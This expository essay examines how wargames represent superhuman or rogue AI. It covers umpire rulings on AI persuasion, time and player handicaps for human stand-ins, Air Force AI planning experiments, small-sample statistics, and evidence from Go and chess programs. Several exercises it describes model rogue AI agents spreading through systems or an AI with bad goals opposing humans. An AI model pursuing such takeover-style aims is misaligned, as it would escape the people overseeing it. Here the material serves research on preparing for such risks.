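The player may also have to represent many AIs at once. In a later session, the organisers imagined thousands or millions of AI factions, with the five largest controlling roughly 90% of the computing power and money. They therefore treated the AIs as one to four main factions and many minor ones. Someone who expects power to be spread more evenly among AIs would have set up the game differently.

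### Exercises that represent the AI differently

No player takes the role of the AI in *Intelligence Rising*. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed the game, which has five versions for different audiences. In the version described in the slides, teams play the United States, China, Alphabet or Tencent for four to six rounds of about 30 minutes. Each round, a team takes two actions, at least one in public, and assigns its researchers to new technologies.

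A successful technology gives a team one point of some kind, such as a point of soft power for automated propaganda. This is the aircraft-carrier method again, with countries and companies as the pieces. A team wins by staying three points ahead in one kind of power for a full turn, or by safely developing a transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a transformative AI without enough safety work.

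RAND used a script for its Robot Insurgency exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 participants in total, including current and former officials. The participants played the US president's senior security advisers, and the facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor. In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

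The AI never spoke to the participants, and its motives stayed unknown. Its next move was scripted before the game began, so good advice in the first turn could not stop it. RAND wanted to find out what information and plans officials would wish they had, so the script was not the serious flaw it would be in a contest. The main finding was that officials needed to know who was responsible for the attack. They wanted to prepare for war with China if China had launched it, but they wanted China's help with containment if a rogue AI had, and they could hardly do both.

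A script also makes an exercise easy to repeat. These runs took two hours, and participants didn't need to prepare. RAND ran 26 more games in the same series, on five other scenarios, between June 2025 and February 2026. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another RAND game, about national leaders who must bring human-level AI into their economies and armed forces while competing with other states.

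If a script is too rigid, a program can play the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that makes a hostile state's decisions in a fictional NATO crisis in the Arctic. That system is meant to imitate a government at a basic level, so the umpire would still have to grant any superhuman abilities.

In D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, a three-round game for about 40 people, a team of three played the AI. Teams could declare almost any action, and the game master decided what happened. Some testers weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or a group of criminals misusing powerful models. One player found the game about as instructive as the AI Futures exercise, although it took an hour and a half instead of more than six hours. The same player wished that the results of creative plans didn't depend on the game master's hurried decisions.

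Another player has proposed a successor game in which the AI team mostly watches at first. It would gain abilities as companies release better models, and the other teams wouldn't know how capable it had become. Limited resources, such as money and computing power, would restrict what companies and governments could do each turn.

| Exercise | Who plays the AI | Where its abilities come from |
|---|---|---|
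| AI Futures exercise | One player | A forecast in which they grow each round |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Nobody | Points that teams earn through research |
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody | A script |
| *The Endgame* | A team of three | The game master's judgement |
| Proposed successor | A team | Levels that unlock as companies release models |

*The Treacherous Turn is finished* announces a role-playing game in which the usual roles are reversed. The players jointly act as an AI with bad goals, and the game master controls the humans who oppose it. The game master then has to judge how competent the humans are, which is easier to base on experience than how competent an AI is.

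### One turn and three umpires

Suppose Red has an AI that runs its diplomacy, and a neutral island lets Blue's warships refuel in its port. In turn 4, the human playing the AI gives the umpire a note proposing to persuade the island's government to close the port to Blue by turn 6. The AI would offer a trade deal and use no threats or bribes. The player doesn't know what would win over the island's ministers, but the AI might.

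The umpire first checks that the plan is possible, and it is, because Red has an embassy on the island and can afford the deal. The umpire then estimates how often good human diplomats would succeed, say 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and decides how many times better the AI's odds would be. If they would be four times better, they become 4 to 4, or a 50% chance. Quadrupling the odds is equivalent to adding about 241 points on the Elo scale.

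The umpire writes down the chance before rolling a 20-sided die, so that the roll can't influence it. Red then learns the ministers' answer, while Blue learns only what it could observe, which may be just that Red's embassy had a busy week.

Three umpires with different beliefs about AI could all follow this procedure faithfully:

| Umpire's belief about AI persuasion | Odds multiplied by | Chance of success | Roll needed | Chance of three successes in a row |
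|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than good diplomats | 1 | 20% | 17 or more | 0.8% |
| Clearly better | 4 | 50% | 11 or more | 12.5% |
| Far better | 16 | 80% | 5 or more | 51% |

For the same player and plan, a roll of 12 leaves the port open under the umpire who thinks AI is no better than a diplomat, and closes it under the other two. If Red needs three such successes to win the war, its chance of winning ranges from less than 1% to about 51%, depending on the umpire.

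People who follow AI closely disagree widely about how persuasive an AI could be. At the conference where he played Kokotajlo's game, Mowshowitz argued with people who thought the best human persuaders were already close to the limit. He found this absurd but could not change their minds. Someone who played the AI Futures exercise twice doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

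Experiments can narrow the range a little. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations about policy and charitable donations. Humans could match the systems only when the researchers restricted what the systems could do. Given these results, an umpire who leaves the odds unchanged has to explain why. But a government deciding whom to let into its port has advisers, allies and perhaps an AI of its own, so the experiments can't show whether to multiply the odds by 4 or by 16.

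### Replaying the designer's beliefs

When the AI wins such a game, the audience mostly learns what the umpire thinks of AI. This serious objection also applies to games without dice. Many participants in the Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the AI had spread in the scenario, which the designers chose. In the proposed successor to *The Endgame*, an AI team that reaches about the sixth level is meant to be almost unstoppable, so the game would be little evidence that advanced AI would be hard to stop.

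Repeating a game many times doesn't remove the problem if the assumptions stay the same. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. But facilitators help produce the patterns they report whenever they rule on an action. Players who learn that rushing to build AI is dangerous may have learned it from the rule that everyone loses when somebody builds it without enough safety work.

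The objection applies much less to findings about the players. The officials in RAND's game disagreed about what to do because they disagreed about who was responsible, and they would probably have disagreed even if the script had described a weaker AI.

The designer can publish written rules before the game that set out the chances and the timetable of abilities. Critics can then see and dispute the assumptions, and the umpire can't quietly help a favourite side. The rules still reflect somebody's beliefs, though, and they tend not to cover plans that nobody expected, which a game about a cleverer opponent most needs to handle.

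Several umpires can also rule on the same plan. At the US Army War College, according to War Room, faculty members discuss students' moves together and use a language model to help flesh out the results. To measure how much the umpires disagree, a designer should have each one write down the plan's chance of success before the discussion. If three umpires write 45%, 50% and 55%, the plan needs little more thought, but if they write 20%, 50% and 80%, the result depends on which umpire rules.

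Drawing one umpire by lot and using that person's numbers for the whole game makes more sense than averaging the umpires' numbers each turn, because the AI's persuasiveness doesn't change from turn to turn according to who is judging it. Averaging also produces an AI of middling ability that perhaps none of the umpires believes in. With the three umpires in the table, the average chance is 50%, so Red would get three successes in a row 12.5% of the time. Drawing lots raises that chance to about 21%, the average of the last column.

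As with planners, extra umpires help less if they all think alike. If the correlation between any two umpires' errors is 0.5, the average of three umpires has a typical error 82% as large as a single umpire's. Averaging a hundred umpires reduces it only to 71%. Recruiting umpires who think differently, such as a diplomat, an engineer and someone who thinks AI is overrated, would help more.

The most informative answer is to run the game again with different assumptions. One participant in the AI Futures exercise played two versions. In one, the US government took the danger seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China took the danger seriously but the US didn't, and the AIs won easily. The players' choices may explain part of the difference, since one organiser thought China could have played more boldly.

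A more systematic test would fix the AI's values instead of rolling for them. For example, comparing good and bad values, each with early and late superhuman persuasion, would require four versions of the game. Running each version five times would take 120 hours at six hours a game. Five runs is still a small sample, because an AI with an even chance of winning would win all five or lose all five about 6% of the time.

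Saving the players' written plans and asking other umpires to rule on them later takes much less work. This shows which rulings umpires disagree on, but not how the rest of the game would have gone, because the players would have made different plans after a different ruling.

Language models could make complete reruns easy. According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project wants to build an online version of its exercise in which language models play the other characters, and it hopes that millions of people will eventually play it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform that already uses language models in wargames for intelligence officers.

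Two researchers argue in *War on the Rocks* that a game played entirely by language models isn't a wargame, because wargames are for studying how people think. That is a good reason not to use such runs to predict what officials would do. The objection matters less if the designer only wants to know whether changing a multiplier from 4 to 16 changes who wins. But a language model acting as umpire has learned about AI from human writing, including forecasts and science fiction, so its rulings need the same checks as a human umpire's.

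## Choosing the size of the handicap and checking its effect

An umpire sets an AI diplomat's odds of success by opinion. A designer can measure the effect of more time, a larger team or delayed reports by playing the same game with and without the handicap.

### The order of work

The designer starts with a question that a game could answer, such as "Does a one-turn delay in reports make a brigade lose the river crossing sooner?" People can play the crossing with and without the delay and count the turns until the brigade loses it. "How will AI change land warfare?" is too broad to test this way.

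The designer also has to choose the measure of success before anyone plays. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) lists the nine steps that researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States follow to build a wargame as an experiment. They decide what to vary and what to measure before they design a prototype. A designer who chooses the measure after the game can nearly always find one that changed. If a game has ten independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

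The next step is to play baseline games, in which both sides have the same clock, the same number of players and equally fresh reports. These games show how much the map favours one side and how much results vary from game to game. They also let people learn the rules, so that nobody later mistakes beginners' confusion for the effect of a report lag.

The designer then adds one handicap and changes nothing else, because if several things change at once, it is hard to tell which one caused the result. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) describe having language models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his simulations,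 but his games differed from theirs in at least two ways, since his players had set goals and chose their moves from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

### Swapping the sides

Playing two games with the sides swapped can cancel the effects of an uneven map and uneven teams, but only if the designer swaps the right thing. Suppose the map is worth 80 Elo points to Blue, team A is 50 points better than team B, and the handicap is worth 100. If A plays Blue as the AI side, its lead is 100 + 80 + 50, or 230 points.

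If the teams trade places on the map while A remains the AI side, A's lead is 100 − 80 + 50, or 70 points. A's average lead over the two games is 150, which is 50 points too high because A had the handicap both times.

It works better to leave the teams where they are and pass the handicap to B. B's lead as the AI side is 100 − 80 − 50, or −30, and the average of 230 and −30 is 100, exactly the value of the handicap. (In win rates, the cancellation is only approximate.)

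Both teams know the scenario better the second time they play it. If the designer repeats the exercise with several pairs of teams, a coin toss should therefore decide which team in each pair has the handicap first.

### Asking how the handicap felt

After each game, the umpire should ask every player to write down which enemy decision hurt their side most, and whether it was a good plan or only looked good because their side made a mistake. Players should do this before the two sides talk, because people who have just heard the winner explain a plan tend to remember it as brilliant.

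If the unaided players mostly describe their own mistakes, or say it felt like fighting a larger army, the handicap has not made the AI side seem cleverer. A designer who wants players to experience being out-thought should change the handicap, even if the AI side is winning at the intended rate.

### What AI planning tools did in 2025

A designer who wants to set a handicap from measured AI performance needs comparisons between AI tools and real staff. Some come from three experiments the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers built planning tools and tried them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

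In the first, in April, four companies and an Air Force team built tools to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews with the tools took a seventh of the time to decide, on average. The software dealt with more than twice as many problems as people alone did and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same rate of error. The crews did their unaided run first, however, so part of the gain may come from practice.

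The task in July was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and an Air Force team took part. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

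Officials gave very different figures for the speed of these tools. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said they were 16 times as fast as people. Major General Robert Claude said that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. The software therefore delivered a set of plans 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared plans per minute and gave a figure of 400 times. The published accounts do not reconcile these numbers.

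Not all the plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on a heat-seeking weapon in cloudy weather. About 70% of one company's recommendations were sound, and Ohlund said correcting a single fault in the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Claude expected that people would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. He also said the programmers had only two weeks and that a system for real use would take longer.

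In the third experiment, in September, seven teams built tools to draft whole courses of action, and battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, to stranger ones, such as protecting a navy ship that was adrift. As Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable.

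This looks like the series' first clear case of a machine planning better as well as faster, but the comparison favours the machine, partly because it sets the best of several tools against typical people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the players under stress. People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the players often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the people running the experiment announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

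Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff produces a plan it can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one 400 times faster would speed up the whole process by only about 8%.

### What a table can deliver

A follow-up experiment in May 2026 linked three kinds of tool. One identified a problem, another matched weapons to it, and a third drafted plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a battle manager said his team could finish five or six tasks in 50 minutes to an hour, the time a single task had taken the week before. This is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

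The table converts the reported ratios into planning time for the stand-in, if the unaided side has ten minutes a turn.

| What was faster | Reported ratio | Stand-in's time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| People using three linked tools, May 2026 | 5 or 6 | 50 to 60 minutes |
| People using tools, April 2025 | 7 | 70 minutes |
| Tools alone, July 2025, Ohlund's figure | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Tools alone, July 2025, time per set of plans | 120 | 20 hours |
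| Tools alone, July 2025, plans per minute | 400 | Nearly 3 days |

A one-day game can reproduce the time ratios for people who use AI tools, though a six-turn game at 7:1 takes seven hours of planning. It can't reproduce the ratios for tools working alone. This limitation matters less if people still read and approve each plan, because their speed limits the force. If each doubling of time adds 60 Elo points, as guessed earlier for a long clock, a 7:1 ratio gives the AI side an advantage of about 170 points, and it should win nearly three games in four.

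Matching a superhuman AI's number of options would take far more people. If the unaided side has two planners, the other side would need 60 for a 30-fold advantage. Each extra planner adds less than the last, so a designer loses little by stopping at four or six.

Order lags are easier to set from these experiments because a lag depends on the minutes saved, not the ratio. The tools in the third experiment saved about 18 minutes per plan. That justifies a lag of roughly one turn in a game where a turn represents 20 minutes of air combat, but no lag in one where a turn represents a day.

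The difference in workable plans suggests another handicap. The best tool did better partly because it retained 20 pages of ranges, rules and missile statistics. The umpire can imitate this by giving the AI side an assistant who knows the rulebook and points out any order that would fail for lack of fuel, range or the right sensor. The unaided side has to find its own mistakes. The stand-in then makes fewer errors without getting any strategic help.

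The DASH figures don't help set a report lag or a rate of false sightings, because the experiments measured planning. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI imitations of commanders will help, and that he plans to give both sides AI tools. For now, a designer has to choose a plausible report lag and test its effect.

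### A worked design with three handicaps

Suppose a designer wants to compare three handicaps: twice as much time for the AI side, four players against two, and a one-turn delay in the unaided side's reports. Each can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Playing each combination twice, with the handicaps switched to the other team the second time, takes 16 games.

| Games | Minutes per turn, AI side against unaided side | Players | Unaided side's reports |
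|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 against 20 | 2 against 2 | Current |
| 3 and 4 | 40 against 20 | 2 against 2 | Current |
| 5 and 6 | 20 against 20 | 4 against 2 | Current |
| 7 and 8 | 20 against 20 | 2 against 2 | One turn old |
| 9 and 10 | 40 against 20 | 4 against 2 | Current |
| 11 and 12 | 40 against 20 | 2 against 2 | One turn old |
| 13 and 14 | 20 against 20 | 4 against 2 | One turn old |
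| 15 and 16 | 40 against 20 | 4 against 2 | One turn old |

The designer needs six people. Two pairs stay together throughout, one as Blue and one as Red, and the other two people join whichever pair is due to have extra players. Neither side has an advantage in games 1 and 2, so the designer labels one pair the AI side in the first game and the other pair in the second, only to count the results. The designer should randomize the order of play, because in the table's order the players would have the most practice by the time they reached the games with every handicap.

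If each game has six turns and the umpire needs ten minutes to resolve each one, a game takes three hours with equal clocks and five with unequal ones. The 16 games take 64 hours in total.

To find the effect of the report lag, the designer subtracts the AI side's win rate in the eight games without the lag from its win rate in the eight games with it. Half the games in each group have the longer clock and half have the extra players, so those advantages balance out. The designer can use the same 16 games to measure the effects of the clock and the extra players. Playing four baseline games and four games with each handicap on its own would also take 16 games, but each comparison would be between two groups of four games instead of two groups of eight.

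### How little 16 games can show

Each win rate comes from only eight games, so chance has a lot of room. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured figure and the true one. For the difference between two win rates near 50%, with eight games behind each, it is

√(0.25/8 + 0.25/8) = 0.25

or 25 percentage points. With N games split evenly between on and off, it is 1/√N, so bringing it down to 10 points takes 100 games. At four hours a game, that is 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

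Suppose the AI side wins six of the eight games with the lag and two of the eight without. The gap is 50 percentage points, but if the lag made no difference and the AI side still won eight of the 16 games, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. If it instead wins seven with the lag and one without, that probability falls to about 1%.

The effect of extra time is even harder to detect. Doubling a player's time should be worth about 60 Elo points, which would raise an even chance of winning to about 59%. The designer would need more than 1,000 games to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5% significance level.

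It is even harder to learn whether two handicaps reinforce each other, for example whether a report lag does more damage when the AI side also has extra time. That comparison uses four win rates, each from four games, and its standard error is 50 percentage points.

All this assumes that the games are independent, but the same six people play all 16, so one gifted planner or one quarrel can affect many of them. Another six people might also give different results.

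A single win rate is just as uncertain. Suppose the AI side wins eight games out of ten with some handicap. The 95% Wilson interval for its true win rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 490 points. A designer who reported only that the handicap is worth 241 points, the lead the Elo formula gives for an 80% score, would leave out that uncertainty.

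### Claiming no more than the games allow

League and Dawson think that many designers of analytic wargames, which are built like scientific experiments to test a hypothesis, overstate their results. Most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed did not adequately work out statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or include enough baseline games. They attribute the small number of runs to real limits on money and time, but say that researchers in other sciences would not accept so few. Similarly, an article in Lawfare says that a one-off game can show a possible future but not that it is the most likely one.

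A designer can learn more from each game by recording a numerical result, such as the turn on which the bridge fell or the ratio of losses, as well as who won. If the winner depends only on whether that number is above the halfway mark, 16 games that record the number can, under ideal conditions, be as informative as about 25 that record only wins.

Even a numerical measure doesn't make a very small experiment reliable. Hurley and Farrell (2025), in *Assessing Small Sample War-Gaming Datasets*, simulated comparisons between an existing force that scored 100 on average and a new one that scored 110. When scores typically varied by 25 points from game to game, a common statistical test missed the improvement 86% of the time with five games for each force and 81% with ten. When the new force averaged 120, the test still missed the improvement about half the time with ten games each. A method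 called resampling missed fewer real improvements, but with five games it also reported a nonexistent improvement about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for the other test. Hurley and Farrell conclude that no test can make up for a shortage of data.

The designer can get more data by running shorter games. The 16 games in the worked design contain 96 turns, so almost a hundred one-turn games would fit into the same 64 hours. The umpire can start each from a saved position just before the decisive turn and give the unaided side an old report to represent the lag. These games can't show how a side adapts to a lag over several turns, which may be what the designer most wants to know.

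Another way is to play online, as Whetzel and colleagues did with SIGNAL, a three-player game about nuclear crises. They used fixed rules so that no umpire had to interpret moves. The game attracted thousands of players, but many complained of waiting several minutes because too few others were on the site at the same time.

Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours, and League and Dawson want designers to use them. They also warn that every copy of a model has the same biases, so playing a thousand games makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias. A designer could have language models play the 16-game design many times to find faults in the rules, then have people play some of the same games to see whether the results agree.

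### Signs of a badly set handicap

Some faults show up long before the statistics do.

| Sign | Likely cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The AI side wins every game | The handicap is too large, or the map already favoured that side | Check the baseline games, then halve the extra time or shorten a lag |
| The AI side wins no more often than in the baseline | Its players have no use for their advantage | Have the spare players attack their own side's plan |
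| The AI side hands in its orders early on most turns | Its allowance is too long for routine turns | Give it one time budget for the whole game |
| Players ask questions to gain time, or plan while the umpire is ruling | The clock misses some of their thinking | Collect the maps at the deadline and whenever the clock stops for a question |
| The unaided side gives up and repeats its old orders | Its players think nothing they do matters | Shorten the lag, or set an aim they can reach |
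| The unaided side keeps sending units down blocked roads | It has too little time to check its orders | Lengthen both clocks in the same proportion |

Two or three straight wins are weak evidence that the AI side is much stronger than its opponent. The AI side would win five games in a row about 3% of the time if the sides were evenly matched, and about 8% of the time if it had a 60% chance of winning each game. The designer should therefore decide in advance when to review the handicap, perhaps after every four games, and change it only then. A designer who adjusts it after every game is mostly reacting to luck, and ends up with a set of games that all had different rules.

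The designer must also keep the games used for tuning separate from the games used as evidence. If the designer adjusts the clock until the AI side wins three games in four, that win rate is a result of the setting, so it can't be presented to a sponsor as evidence of how often AI would win. The designer can report how the unaided side tried to cope in those games and which of its defences worked.

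## What a human stand-in cannot show about superhuman strategy

A designer can tune a handicap until the AI side wins three games in four, as a much stronger player would. But the AI side's plans still come from people, which suggests an argument against the whole method:

1. Handicaps help people find more of the plans that people can find.
2. A superhuman strategist could also find plans that people would miss.
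3. Those plans would give it most of its advantage.

If all of this is true, a game with a human stand-in leaves out the plans that matter most. Board games are a good way to test this argument because programs already play several of them better than any person, and researchers can study every move.

### A dog's mind at high speed

Giving human players extra time might not be enough to simulate a superhuman AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in more than speed. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

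Vinge thought that even the weak kind would be formidable. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape for every week that passed outside. A stand-in with six times the opponent's thinking time falls far short of that speedup.

Unlike dogs, people write down what they learn and teach it to each other, so a thousand years of human thinking adds up to a great deal. In a single wargame, though, a team's chance of finding a plan depends on how likely each planner is to think of it. By the truth-wins formula used earlier for teams, eight independent planners have a 57% chance of finding a plan that one officer in ten would think of. If only one officer in a thousand would think of it, their chance is 0.8%. Most of the plans that a handicap adds are therefore ones the unaided side might have thought of with some luck.

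### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, has pointed out that we can expect a better chess player to win even if we can't say how. An amateur can be confident that a world champion will beat a club player, but can't predict the champion's moves. An amateur who could predict them all could play them, and would be as good as the champion.

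A designer can't write down a superhuman AI's real plan, just as an amateur can't write down an expert's. Vinge noticed the same problem among novelists, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what would happen after such minds appeared.

The designer can still have an umpire declare the result, as with the neutral island's port. The players then learn the consequences of losing the port, but not how to prevent the loss. That may be enough for a navy deciding how much fuel to store elsewhere, but it is of little use to diplomats who want to practise keeping the port open.

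Some features of a better player's moves are predictable. An amateur can expect a chess champion to protect the king, and officers can expect an AI commander to need ammunition, recent reports and working radios, whatever its plan. The unaided side can practise cutting off all three by playing against a human stand-in.

### What Go professionals missed for 66 years

The history of Go shows how much a whole profession can overlook. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen instead. The smaller the gap between the two estimates, the better the move.

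The quality of professional Go play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared. Professionals also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move outside a known sequence reduced the chance of winning by an average of about 0.6 percentage points compared with other moves, but afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points.

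Memorising the programs' moves can explain at most part of the players' improvement. Human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game had reached a position that nobody had seen before. The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though it is hard to think of another cause that would have acted so suddenly.

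Go professionals had far more time, colleagues and records of past games than any team playing the AI in a wargame will have. They still missed ideas they were able to use within a few years of seeing a machine play them. This supports the claim that a superhuman strategist would find plans that people miss. It also suggests that people could understand some of these plans but miss them because they don't look for them.

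### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

If people can learn such ideas, a designer could train the stand-in. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for ideas that human games did not seem to contain and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers and solved new puzzles of the same kind.

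All four grandmasters improved. The paper's percentages work out to 13 of 52 puzzles in which they matched AlphaZero's move before the lesson, and 24 of 52 after it. One grandmaster went from 0 to 5 out of 12, while another got only one more puzzle right. Nobody attempted the second set without the lesson, so easier puzzles may explain part of the gain. The researchers also chose ideas that seemed teachable, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are too complicated for anyone to learn.

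One puzzle shows what such a plan can look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked its opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move slightly weakened the opponent's king, which in one line of play made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. In a wargame, the first step of such a plan would probably look like a wasted turn.

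### Better judgement against more time

Commanders can't see the whole battlefield the way chess and Go players see the whole board. The closest test with hidden information is Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a Fog of War chess program that beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4 and weaker players by 97 to 3.

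Those games were fast, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. That is the usual speed for Fog of War chess, but people generally play worse when they hurry, so a slower match might have been closer.

Zhang and Sandholm also ran an experiment that would be very hard to do with people. They had copies of Obscuro play each other with different amounts of thinking time. They then replaced one copy's method of judging positions, a neural network from the chess engine Stockfish, with a cruder one based only on the pieces left and the number of squares each player could see. The table converts some of the scores into Elo points.

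| Stronger version against weaker version | Stronger version's score | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of a second a move against 1/16 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1 second against 1/2 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 4 seconds against 2 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 16 seconds against 8 | 52.3% | 16 |
| Normal judgement against crude judgement, both with 5 seconds | 81.9% | 262 |

Increasing thinking time from 1/16 of a second to 16 seconds takes eight doublings and adds about 240 points. Better judgement was therefore worth slightly more than 256 times as much thinking time. If every further doubling added 16 points, the copy with the crude judgement would need more than 65,000 times as long to catch up.

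Good judgement is arguably the product of earlier thinking. Stockfish's network needed training, and AlphaZero developed its ideas by playing against itself. This suggests giving the AI side practice instead of more time to think. A stand-in who has played the scenario fifty times, perhaps mostly in short games that start at the decisive turn, would have an advantage that an extra hour can't provide.

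In the video game StarCraft II, players command armies in real time, so a program could win simply by giving orders faster than any person can. DeepMind handicapped its program AlphaStar by limiting how often it could act, and in 2019 AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest rank. Good decisions must have accounted for much of its success, although a speed limit doesn't make a program less precise. Anyone who puts a real AI into a wargame can run a similar test by giving it the same time limits as its opponents and seeing how much of its advantage remains.

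### How much the strange plans matter

These results support the claims that handicaps mostly add human plans and that machines find plans of other kinds. They give less support to the claim that most of a machine's advantage comes from strange plans.

In Go, even moves that weren't new improved by about 0.6 percentage points after AlphaGo. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains add up, they come to about 18 percentage points by move 60. A superhuman player can build a winning position from many slightly better moves without making a surprising one.

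The program DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022), it won 84% of its games against human experts, and several of its tactics were ones that people use. For instance, it left certain pieces unmoved to hide their ranks, which a patient human stand-in could also do.

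War may reward strange plans even less, because so much goes wrong. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called this friction. If each step of a plan has a 90% chance of working, an ingenious plan with ten steps succeeds about 35% of the time, and a plain one with three steps about 73%. A superhuman strategist might therefore often choose a plan that a competent human officer could have written.

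Good judgement still helps despite friction, but a short wargame can understate an advantage that would show up in a long war. If a better strategist wins 55% of engagements where an equal one would win 50%, luck will hide the difference in a game with six engagements. Over 101 independent engagements, the better strategist wins the majority about 84% of the time.

Poor data may be a more serious limit. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that AI systems learn patterns from the past and could fail badly in the unprecedented situations that war keeps producing. They describe an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which students wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. The lead facilitator noticed that neither the scenario, the students, nor the college's AI tool had mentioned Taiwan.

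Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The comparison was also unfair to the tool, because the facilitator considered how student proposals had changed over time, while the tool had only the material it was given. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the idea that machines can only rearrange what people already know, but it trained using the exact rules of chess.

No simulator reproduces war exactly. A program trained on a computer wargame might discover that tanks in the game never run out of fuel, and base its whole strategy on that error. No human opponent would foresee the strategy, and it would fail within the first week of a real war.

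A sped-up human team may be quite a good model of early military AI. The planning tools in the Air Force's 2025 experiments were useful mainly because they produced many workable plans quickly. A stand-in with extra time, several colleagues and an assistant who knows the rulebook can simulate much of that speed and volume. The argument about unforeseeable plans applies more to later systems that could learn war as thoroughly as AlphaZero learned chess.

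### When the umpire rejects a sound plan

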